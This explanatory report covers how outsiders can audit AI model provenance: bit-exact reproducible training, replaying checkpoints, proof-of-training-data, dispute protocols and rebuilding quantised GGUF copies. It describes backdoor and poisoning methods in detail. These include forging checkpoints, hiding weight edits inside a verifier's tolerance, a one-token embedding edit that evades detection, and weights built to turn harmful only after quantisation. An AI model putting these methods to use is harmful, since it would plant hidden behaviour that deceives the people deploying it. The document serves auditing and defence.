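CertiSum works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent AMD and NVIDIA GPUs support directly. Numbers come in blocks of 32 that share one scale, which is a power of two. Apart from its sign, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale. Every number in a row is therefore a whole number times a common unit. To multiply two rows, the GPU multiplies matching entries and adds the products:

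*s* = *λ*(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₙbₙ*)

Here the *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are whole numbers, and *λ* is the product of the two rows' units. The GPU adds in a 32-bit format that can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). Let *T* be the sum of the absolute values of the products *aᵢbᵢ*. No partial sum of these products can exceed *T* in magnitude, whatever the order of addition. If *T* is below 2²⁴ and *λ* is neither too large nor too small for the format, no addition rounds and every order gives the same bits.

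Working out *T* for each result would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead collects three figures for each row while converting it to 4 bits: the sum of the absolute values (*L*), the largest absolute value (*M*) and the sum of the squares (*Q*). *T* can never exceed any of these:

*Lₐ* × *M_b*, *Mₐ* × *L_b*, √(*Qₐ* × *Q_b*)

For the rows (3, −2, 1) and (4, 1, −2), the products are 12, −2 and −2, so *T*, the sum of their absolute values, is 16. The three upper limits on *T* are 24, 21 and about 17.1. CertiSum uses the smallest, and if that is below 2²⁴, *T* must be too.

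If this check fails, CertiSum can try two tighter but slower checks and then recompute the result exactly. A fast result that fails a check may still be exact. When several GPUs share a sum, they exchange exact partial sums and round only at the end. They also assign numbers to blocks by position in the whole matrix, because otherwise splitting the matrix differently across GPUs would change the blocks' scales.

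On web text, 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplication needed no more than 24 bits. However, CertiSum skips the quick check for attention and for nearly all the multiplications that compute changes to the weights, and runs them on slower exact kernels instead. These operations account for 46 to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

Rhyner and colleagues tested the method by continuing the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps. They trained it on web text and on code, using both AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, with one and with four GPUs of each type. With CertiSum, the losses were identical at every step, and the final weights and optimizer states had the same hashes.

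In this test, though, the four GPUs each computed a separate part of the results, and no single sum was split between them. A separate test, on AMD hardware only, covered the harder case in which GPUs share a sum. The team changed the number of GPUs or the way they shared the work every 40 steps, and CertiSum still matched a run on one GPU to the last bit. The version without exact sums began to differ at step 41, right after the first change.

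On smaller inputs, the extra time was 15.4 to 77.3%. Compared with BF16 training instead, CertiSum was about as fast or up to 1.24 times faster on the larger inputs, because 4-bit arithmetic is faster, but it was slower on some smaller inputs. Moving from web pages to code lengthened each step by 16 to 22%, mostly because of extra checks and exact sums. Rhyner and colleagues expect the method to work for other formats with shared scales, but numbers with more bits would pass the fast check less often.

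### Leaving the trainer's kernels alone

OPEN-1B and CertiSum both require the trainer to replace its basic operations, which a lab with finely tuned software may refuse to do. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) proposed a different method, in which the trainer rounds intermediate results to fewer digits. This removes most small differences between machines, but values very close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. If the trainer gets 2.3449 and the auditor gets 2.3451, rounding to three digits gives 2.34 and 2.35. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the record. *Hawkeye* (Badash et al., 2026), which Srivastava and Boneh also co-wrote, says that storing these decisions places a heavy burden on the trainer.

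Hawkeye requires no changes from the trainer. The auditor imitates the trainer's GPU on an ordinary processor, and so has to know which GPU the trainer used. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, add and round internally, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by experiment. To find the order of addition, they fed in large numbers that cancel out, along with tiny ones. If the tiny numbers were intact in the result, the chip must have added the large ones together separately. In a 16-bit format, NVIDIA's Ampere chips add eight products to the running total and then the next eight. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

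The resulting simulator matched the real chips in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. But it is very slow, taking between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Badash and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for an auditor because each computation needs checking only once. That seems optimistic for training. Judging by the speed measurements for OPEN-1B, one main-phase step of that small model involves as much arithmetic as nearly 400,000 such multiplications, which would take the processor more than six months. Badash and colleagues plan to make a faster version that runs on GPUs.

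Badash and colleagues also leave attention, other makers' chips and complete models to future work. A full replay needs more than a simulated Tensor Core, because it must also reproduce how cuBLAS splits a large multiplication into pieces. Yang and colleagues reconstructed those decisions from the outside and wrote kernels that matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. The two projects could complement each other, but they disagree on one detail. Yang and colleagues assume that a Tensor Core adds the products within one 16-bit instruction exactly, whereas in Hawkeye's tests it dropped digits. The disagreement doesn't affect kernels that run on the same Tensor Cores as cuBLAS, but anyone who moves the reconstruction to an ordinary processor will have to find out which is correct.

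### Can anyone reproduce a trained model bit for bit?

The common claim that nobody can repeat a training run to the last bit was true of ordinary training and often still is. Donaghy and colleagues make it even about projects such as OLMo and Pythia, whose makers publish the weights, the data and the recipe. Someone who follows the recipe on different hardware should expect a similar model with a different hash.

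A training run can be repeated to the last bit on the same equipment. In one of Rhyner and colleagues' experiments, BF16 and ordinary 4-bit training each reproduced their own results exactly when repeated on the same two GPUs. Large developers have reason to want this too, if only to find bugs. Yang and colleagues describe the training software behind DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as deterministic from end to end. They say DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, gave each part of the GPU a separate buffer so that it could add the results in a fixed order, and turned off compiler shortcuts that change rounding. DeepSeek's matrix multiplication reportedly matched or beat the usual method in most major cases. This is the largest example here, but it concerns DeepSeek's own software and hardware. Outsiders can't repeat the run without all the data,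 and Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as open-weight rather than fully open.

In 2026, small or short training runs became repeatable to the last bit across different makers' hardware. CertiSum's test between AMD and NVIDIA hardware covered about 0.8 million tokens per dataset. OPEN-1B's complete training run covered 400 billion tokens, but Gensyn hasn't reported a second complete run on other hardware that ended in the same hash.

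*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models "a tractable engineering problem". Its main evidence comes from running finished models, including an 8-billion-parameter model that produced 1,000 identical outputs with a slowdown of about 61.5%, which later work reduced to about 34%. It also cites reproducible reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The conclusion is plausible, but reproducing a finished model's output is a much smaller task than reproducing months of training.

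Of the training systems that Rhyner and colleagues compare, only OPEN-1B and CertiSum get the top rating for producing identical bits on hardware from different makers. Neither has been tested on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or on thousands of GPUs. A training run that normally takes three months would take more than fifteen months at OPEN-1B's smallest measured slowdown.

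## Auditing a training run by replaying parts of it

Someone who can't afford to repeat a whole training run can still repeat parts of it. Suppose the publisher of the hospital's model releases the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer state (running figures that help determine how far each training step moves each weight). An auditor with one GPU can load a checkpoint, train on the data that supposedly came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. It is hard to decide how close the match must be and how many segments to replay.

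### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. A thief who copies the finished weights has no checkpoints from the run that made them, and the scheme tries to make faking a believable set as expensive as training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

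1. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and records the settings, the random seeds and the order of the data.
2. The trainer gives this record, called a training transcript, to a verifier.
3. The verifier looks for odd jumps in the loss or in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, and chooses some segments to replay.
4. The verifier retrains each chosen segment and measures how far its result is from the trainer's checkpoint.

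Honest replays on different hardware rarely match exactly, so the verifier allows a tolerance. If *W*₀ is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, *W* is the trainer's checkpoint at the end and *Ŵ* is the verifier's result, the error is

‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ ÷ ½( ‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W* − *W*₀‖ )

The bars stand for straight-line distance, so the error is the distance between the two results divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. The segment passes if the error is below a limit, *ε*.

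Under proof-of-learning, the trainer picks the starting weights and the order of the data, and later papers showed how to abuse both choices. A forger can pick starting weights that look random but are close to the stolen ones, and statistical checks on the starting weights are too loose to prevent this. A forger can also add computed noise to the training examples, or reorder them, so that training moves the weights towards the stolen ones. The verifier's replay then succeeds because it repeats the forged steps.

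### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer has to convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced the weights, even if the trainer is willing to spend more on cheating than on training. Their main defence forces the trainer to fix the data before training starts, by computing the random seed *s* from the data:

*s* = H( H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*dₐ*) ∘ *r* )

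H is a hash function, the *dᵢ* are the training examples, and ∘ joins values end to end. The trainer chooses *r*, a 32-bit number, to allow several experiments on the same data. A public generator turns *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document changes both completely, so a forger can't tailor the examples to weights from later in training. The verifier can recompute *s* from the hashes of the examples alone.

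This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the trainer doesn't know the data in advance and so can't hash it. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in later stages of training.

Choi and colleagues also found a way to check every checkpoint without retraining. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage is usually largest at the first checkpoint after that text. The verifier measures the advantage as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the training document. If a checkpoint shows no advantage on the data that supposedly produced it, the trainer probably faked the checkpoint.

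The same measurement also limits how much data the trainer could have skipped. The verifier calculates how much each document's advantage rose during the segment, then finds the level below which 10% of the held-out documents fall. If only 2% of the segment's own documents fall below that level, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment's documents.

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000.

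| Attack | What the trainer does | How the verifier can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another that used undeclared data | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no advantage on the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Hides the jump behind invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no advantage on their supposed data |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many documents show little advantage, and a replay confirms it |
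| Addition | Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights move unusually far if the extra data is concentrated in a few segments, and a replay confirms it |

With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any segments that are retrained. On their own, the tests can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to look for. A trainer who adds data to a segment can also skip some of the declared data there, which keeps the weights from moving suspiciously far.

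### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose a segment moves the weights by 10 units, and two honest replays typically end up 0.5 units apart. To avoid accusing honest trainers, the verifier sets the limit at 0.8 units, or 8% of the segment's movement. A dishonest trainer can then shift the checkpoint by another 0.6 units in a direction of its choice. With millions of weights, that direction will be almost at right angles to the random noise, so the total gap is √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.78 units. This is below the limit, so the segment passes.

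The verifier replays the next segment from the altered checkpoint, so the trainer can make the same change again. Ten such changes add up to 6 units unless later training undoes them. These numbers are invented, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could insert a backdoor by making changes to the weights that are too small for their protocol to detect.

Small additions of data are just as hard to detect. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, or about 420,000 tokens, which is about a sixtieth as many. Badash and colleagues also object that nobody has shown that a tolerance is safe against someone who hides a change within the rounding noise. Tolerance-based replay is therefore better suited to a regulator who wants to know whether a developer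 trained on a large undeclared dataset than to a hospital worried about a backdoor.

### OPEN-1B's exact audit

Gensyn designed OPEN-1B's training so that an auditor doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences between the original run and a replay. After every step, the cluster hashed the data it had used, the weights, the optimizer state and the gradients (the changes to the weights computed from each GPU's data). An auditor's replay has to produce the same hash, so a single different bit counts as a failure.

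In the main phase of training, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches per step. The auditor's computer processes all 288 batches one at a time, adds the gradients in the order the cluster used, and then updates the weights. It keeps only a few partial sums at a time and can move those it isn't using to disk.

Hashing took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on the full cluster. Publishing the full state after every step would have been impractical. Judging by the number formats, one copy is about 16 GB, so copies from all 80,957 steps would fill 1.3 petabytes. Gensyn instead published a checkpoint every 100 steps, about 13 terabytes in total. To check step 40,050, an auditor has to load the checkpoint from step 40,000 and replay 50 steps.

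Suppose the trainer had slipped a poisoned batch into step 40,030. An auditor who replayed that stretch with the declared data would get hashes that stop matching the trainer's at step 40,030. An auditor who started from the checkpoint at step 40,100 would find nothing wrong, because the later steps follow correctly from the poisoned weights. The final weights are only as trustworthy as the least-checked stretch before them, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors who together cover the whole run.

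They don't report how long a replay takes on ordinary hardware. The cluster took 28 seconds for a typical main-phase step. At the speed they measured on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step, 25 hours for 100 steps and 2.4 years for the whole run. A laptop would be much slower than an H100, which is a data-centre GPU.

They also give no figure for how much of the run anyone has audited, which matters because Gensyn has a commercial interest in reproducible AI. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn's network runs markets in which people back their beliefs with money, and settles them with AI systems whose output others can reproduce exactly. Replays by people with no stake in the company would be more convincing than Gensyn's own checks. Outsiders could audit OPEN-1B this way, but none has yet published a replay.

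### How many segments to replay

Suppose *m* of a run's *N* segments are false, and auditors draw *k* segments at random, with repeats allowed. Each draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*

For a run with 1,000 segments, this gives:

| False segments | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
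|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,302 |
| 10 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 230 |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 22 |

Random checks are good at catching a trainer who cheated throughout the run, but poor at catching one who changed a single segment. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would fill less than a tenth of one main-phase step of OPEN-1B, so a trainer could fit them all into one segment. Souly and colleagues spread theirs through the data, so it isn't clear that a backdoor planted in one segment would survive the rest of training.

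A 10% chance of being caught may still deter a company with a reputation to lose, as long as it can't predict which segments will be replayed. The company therefore has to publish all its hashes before anyone chooses the segments.

Covering every segment with independent random draws is wasteful, because auditors keep drawing segments that others have already checked. For *N* segments, the expected number of draws is *N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*), or about 7,500 for 1,000 segments. OPEN-1B has 810 segments between checkpoints, so uncoordinated auditors would need about 5,900 draws. At the H100 speed above, that is more than 17 years of GPU time, compared with less than four for the original training.

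A shared list of stretches already checked would bring the total back to 2.4 years, but then everyone has to trust whoever marks a stretch as checked. A dishonest trainer could volunteer to check the falsified stretch and report that it matched. Donaghy and colleagues don't explain how their scheme would handle this. One remedy is to give each stretch to several unrelated auditors. If one auditor in ten is dishonest, three chosen at random will all be dishonest about one time in a thousand.

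### When two replays disagree

If an auditor reports a mismatch and the trainer denies it, a referee can use a dispute protocol to find out who is wrong with very little computing power. Both sides commit to a hash of the training state after every step. They agree on the starting state and disagree about the final one, so the referee asks both for their hash at the midpoint. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they differ, it comes at or before the midpoint. The referee then asks for the hashes at the middle of the half that contains the first disagreement.

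The referee needs at most 17 questions to find the first step, out of OPEN-1B's 80,957, on which the two sides disagree. It can then search the operations within that step in the same way until it finds one, such as a single matrix multiplication, where both sides agree on the inputs but not on the output. The referee recomputes that operation to see which side was right.

Verde, which Gensyn published in 2025, is a refereed protocol of this kind for machine-learning programs. It relies on RepOps, the library later used for OPEN-1B, because two parties whose chips round differently would otherwise end up in a dispute even though neither had cheated. The rounding method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh serves the same purpose. Their paper, *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, describes a client who pays a service to train a model and an auditor to check it.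 If the search finds a discrepancy, the client can refuse the model or take legal action. A client who doubts the auditor, for instance because a second auditor disagrees, can challenge the evidence.

These protocols only work if at least one party has computed the correct answer and is willing to object. If the trainer and the only auditor collude, they submit the same false hashes and no dispute arises. The referee also has to be honest, though anyone with the inputs can check its one calculation. The protocols reduce the referee's work, but the challenger still has to replay enough of the run to notice that something is wrong.

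### What a perfect replay leaves open

An exact replay of the entire run would show that the declared data and code produced these weights, but not that the data were harmless. OPEN-1B's training data came from four public collections with 332 million documents, and Gensyn relied mainly on the quality filters that the makers of those collections had already applied. Nobody can read that many documents, and a replay would still match if 250 of them were malicious. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", because the auditor can know which documents the model was trained on but not what it learned from them.

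The trainer also needs to explain the run's starting point. Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, is much harder when a public generator produces every number from a short seed, because the trainer can then choose only the seed. But the trainer could still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best, and even Choi and colleagues' scheme leaves about 4.3 billion values of *r* to choose from. OPEN-1B's seed is 42, which programmers often pick out of habit, so it gives little reason for suspicion.

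A fine-tuned model starts from someone else's weights. Even if replaying the fine-tuning of the hospital's model could confirm every step the publisher took, the base model might still have a backdoor. The hospital would also need an audit of the base model, but very few base models come with enough material for one.

### Auditors who can keep a secret

All of this requires data and checkpoints that most developers won't publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) describes an unusually complete release from the OpenEuroLLM consortium, with checkpoints, code, settings, logs and the data for the main training phase. In early December 2026, the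 consortium was still preparing the data for the final phase. Until it publishes that data, outsiders can't replay the steps that led directly to the released weights.

A developer might agree to show its records to an auditor but not to the public. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the check on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to any other network. The developer would hand over only hashes in advance, then load the data and weights onto the cluster for the check. If the auditor doesn't have hardware like the developer's, it could ask the developer to retrain a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, then pick a smaller segment from those, and repeat this until the segment is small enough for the auditor to replay.

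*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would collect training data, license it to commercial developers and check that participating developers used no other data. Because the trust would already hold the data, a developer would have less to disclose, though a replay would still expose its weights and methods. The plan depends on governments giving the trust enough power to make developers take part.

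Replaying parts of a training run can't reveal a run that the developer never disclosed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this problem by having a government or an international agency monitor the chips. The chips' built-in software saves a hash of the weights held in memory at random moments. For each hash, the developer has to supply a hashed transcript of the training that produced those weights, which the developer and the monitoring body check together without the developer revealing its data. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips for missing logs and signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send those chips to a neutral site.

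The same arithmetic gives the number of replays and the number of inspections. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. A worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips would need about 232,000 inspections a year. That would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell model training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

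With a confidential auditor, the hospital would receive a signed statement that the replay matched. That is better than the publisher's own word, but the hospital would have to trust the auditor, whose work it can't repeat. Exact reproducibility would help, because several auditors could each sign the hash of the final weights, and the hospital could compare it with the hash of the weights it downloaded.

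A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for an auditor. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing the secret inputs. The trainer would prove that training on data with a published root hash produced weights with a published hash, and the hospital could check the proof itself. In 2023 both Choi and colleagues and Shavit ruled out cryptographic proofs for large training runs because they were far too slow. Proving training runs for the largest models is still a research project, and a deployable proof of concept is perhaps three years away.

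## Rebuilding compressed copies of a signed model

An audit of a training run ends with the full-precision weights, and the developer signs those same weights. The hospital probably runs a third party's quantised copy. Many such copies are GGUF files made with llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face has over 70,000 models in the k-quants, GGUF's most popular family of formats.

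Quantisation is a build step in which the signed weights are the source code and the quantising program is the compiler. Repeating it takes far less computation than repeating training. Liu and Tsai rebuilt quantised copies of models with up to 7 billion parameters on an Apple M4 machine and an ordinary workstation.

### How block quantisation works

A common 4-bit format, Q4_K, divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores each weight as a code, a whole number from 0 to 15. Each block also has a scale and an offset, from which the program recovers an approximate weight:

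weight ≈ scale × code + offset

Suppose a block contains only the weights 0.11, 0.32 and 0.58, with an offset of zero. With a scale of 0.1, the codes are 1, 3 and 6, which stand for 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Keeping those codes but lowering the scale to 0.0989 reduces the total squared error by about 6%. The quantiser looks for improvements like this in every block, in a step called the scale search. It changes the scale slightly, rounds the weights to new codes, works out which scale and offset fit those codes best, and keeps the result if the error is smaller. It then compresses the scales and offsets too, in groups of eight blocks.

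Some weights affect the output more than others. To find the most important ones, the publisher of the copy can run the model on sample text and save a calibration file, called an importance matrix, or imatrix, in llama.cpp's documentation. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers, and the file contains sums of their squares. The scale search then penalizes errors more heavily in the weights that matter most.

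The scale search also makes these files hard to rebuild. If one machine fuses multiplications with additions and another doesn't, they can compute different scales for the same block, which also changes some of the codes. Liu and Tsai quantised one model with the default software on an Apple chip (arm64) and on a standard PC processor (x86). For three of the four formats they tried, the two machines produced different files. The files matched for the fourth format, Q8_0, which has no scale search. Repeating the quantisation on the same machine always gave the same bytes.

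Removing dates and folder names, as Debian's volunteers did, doesn't help here because the differences are in the weights themselves.

### What the publishers of popular copies disclose

In their preprint, Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. From each, they picked a typical file, read its header, and checked whether an outsider could get the original weights, any calibration file, the quantiser version and a description of the build environment.

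None of the 198 passed. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148. That count is generous because the parent model's weights were accepted even when the copy came from a fine-tuned version. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must include full-precision weights. Nineteen model cards (the descriptions on the repositories' pages) listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those were from two publishers who use standard templates. No card listed the compiler, the type of processor or the compiler setting that controls fusing.

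The zero reflects what publishers disclosed, and the file format made that result almost certain. The GGUF specification from the ggml project has standard fields for the person who quantised the model and for the source repository, but none for the build environment. Without a record, a verifier can still try likely environments until a hash matches. Liu and Tsai rebuilt three of the 198 sampled files this way, so the share of files that someone could rebuild is above zero, but nobody has measured it.

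### What the rebuilds matched

For the trial, they chose four repositories from one publisher who, unusually, shares the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. They rebuilt two files from each, one in Q4_K_M (a mix of formats based on Q4_K) and one in Q8_0. The table shows how many tensors (arrays of weights) matched the published file exactly.

| Published copy | Tensors | x86, model card only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and compiler setting |
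|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

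Using only the information on the card, Liu and Tsai matched one of the eight files. The first missing fact was the recipe, meaning the format of each tensor. "Q4_K_M" is the name of a preset that stores most tensors in 4 bits and some in more, but publishers can override it with options listed in Debian's manual page for the quantiser. This publisher had kept some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at 32 bits and moved others to 5, 6 or 8 bits. The card didn't mention this, but the header of the finished file lists the format of every tensor, so Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe from there.

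The second was the compiler setting, which turns fusing off. It made no difference on x86, where recent releases don't fuse these operations anyway, but on arm64 no Q4_K_M file matched without it. With both facts supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. Two of the arm64 failures were trivial, because one tensor in each file had blocks of zeros, which the two chips store using different codes for the same value.

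Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the published Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B, and the best matched half the tensors. The publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that adapts its quantising code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Four honest rebuilds of a smaller model from the same release gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. Old copies may therefore remain unverifiable unless the publisher remembers which machine was used.

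The recipe problem affects more than one model family. The same publisher had quantised a Granite model from IBM with a newer release, and 263 of its 363 tensors matched before the recipe was known, compared with all 363 afterwards. But a trial with one cooperative publisher is weak evidence about the other 60.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate the published calibration file. They used the same text, the same weights and the stated release, but none of the file's 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but it changed 141 of the 335 tensors when they quantised the model again. They ran the calculation only on CPUs, and the publisher may well have used a GPU, which llama.cpp's documentation recommends for speed. Turning off fusing didn't help, so for now the publisher has to supply the file.

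### Why a signature on the copy is not enough

A signature on the copy shows who made it but doesn't link it to the developer's weights. Comparing the copy's hash with the developer's doesn't help either, because even a correctly made copy has different bytes. To check the link, someone has to repeat the quantisation on the developer's weights and compare the result with the copy.

Liu and Tsai therefore want the maker of the copy to sign a manifest of everything that went into it. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the work and post signed results in a transparency log, where the hospital could look them up. The tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs and publishes rebuild results for copies made with it.

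Before quantising, the maker of the copy converts the signed weights from the developer's format to a full-precision GGUF file, and this step needs checking too. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model and got identical bytes. But that was the smaller model from the older release, whose quantised copy they couldn't rebuild, so they confirmed conversion and quantisation only on separate models.

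The comparison also covered only the weights. A GGUF file includes the tokenizer and chat template, and the rebuild took these from the publisher's full-precision file. A backdoor in the template would be in both versions, so the hospital has to compare the tokenizer and template with the developer's originals.

### How much tampering honest variation can hide

If honest rebuilds differ, a verifier might accept small differences and look only for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their two arm64 builds, one with fusing and one without, differed in 0.22% of the weights, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. An attacker who raises or lowers a 4-bit code by one usually moves the weight by about 27% of that standard deviation.

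The test counts the weights that changed by more than 10% of the standard deviation. Across five pairs of known environments, up to 0.19% of the weights in honest rebuilds changed that much, so a lower threshold would flag some honest rebuilds. With the threshold at that level, the test caught every altered model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been changed at random. An attacker could stay just below 0.2% and still change about 2 million weights. A verifier who knew which two environments were involved could reduce that number to about 200,000. The 0.2% figure depends on those five pairs and would rise if the verifier had to allow for more environments.

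Random changes are also a poor model of an attack. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses one table both to read tokens and to score candidates for the next one. Liu and Tsai changed a single token's row in that table by amounts too small for the test to count. A second test, which looks for the largest single change, missed the edit too. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Sharif's draft standard lets a publisher state an error tolerance for each layer, and an edit like this could probably stay within it.

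Rebuilding a random sample of the file would not save much work. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If an attacker had altered 100 of those groups, a verifier would need to rebuild about 810,000 groups for a 95% chance of including an altered one, and would have to download all the source weights anyway. Rebuilding the whole file and requiring identical bytes is simpler.

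That would be easier if llama.cpp turned off fusing by default. In the one model Liu and Tsai measured, turning it off raised perplexity (lower is better) from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to change the default was still open in September 2026.

### Weights designed to turn harmful when quantised

Even an exact rebuild doesn't help if the attack is in the signed weights. Egashira and colleagues showed how to make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after an honest third party quantises it:

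1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker quantises it and notes, for each weight, the original value and the value that the quantised copy would restore.
3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again, but lets each weight move only between those two values.

In the earlier example, the weight 0.32 has the code 3, which stands for 0.30. The attacker can move the weight anywhere between 0.30 and 0.32, and it will usually still get the code 3. Small changes like this across billions of weights are enough to hide the bad behaviour, and quantisation removes these changes. The attack could fail if the scale search chose new scales, so the attacker doesn't change the weights that influence the scales most.

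In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of the attacked model's code completions passed a security scanner at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the original model. In Q4_K_M, only 20.0% passed. In another test, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%. In both tests, quantisation lowered the attacked model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about one point. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell further, from 48.8 to 43.1 in the code test and from 52.3 to 45.0 in the McDonald's test. A single set of weights could also target nine formats, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the hospital will choose.

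Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and didn't get a working attack. This result offers little reassurance, because they call the run preliminary and the original experiments succeeded on several larger models.

The hospital should test the quantised file it will use, because the attacked Llama model would have looked safer than the original in tests at full precision. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising also worked as a defence, but the right amount varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B needed noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 and began to degrade at 0.001, the amount a smaller Qwen model needed. Anyone who adds noise also has to record the amount and the random seed, because nobody can rebuild the copy without them.

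### What to record with a quantised copy

A publisher who wants others to be able to check a copy should sign one manifest with these entries:

- **Source weights:** the hashes of the developer's signed files and of the full-precision GGUF file, with the release of the conversion program. In the trial, a newer converter produced the same weights but different metadata.
- **Quantiser:** the exact release, and any changes the publisher made to it.
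- **Build environment:** the compiler and its version, the type of processor, the instruction set and the setting for fused operations.
- **Recipe:** the format of every tensor, not just a label such as Q4_K_M.
- **Calibration file:** the file itself and its hash, or a statement that there was none. The sample text should come with it, because a hash shows which file the publisher used but not whether someone designed it to do harm.
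- **Other components:** the tokenizer, chat template and remaining metadata.
- **Result:** one hash of the whole file and another of the weights alone. The quantiser can write the calibration file's location on the publisher's disk into the metadata, so an honest rebuild may match only the second.

Publishers can start now, because the GGUF specification lets them add fields of their own for the build details.

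## What the customer of a hosted model cannot see

Signed manifests, replayed training steps and rebuilt copies all require files that the hospital doesn't have for its hosted model. The hospital has to rely on the provider's statements and on what it can observe from its own end of the connection.

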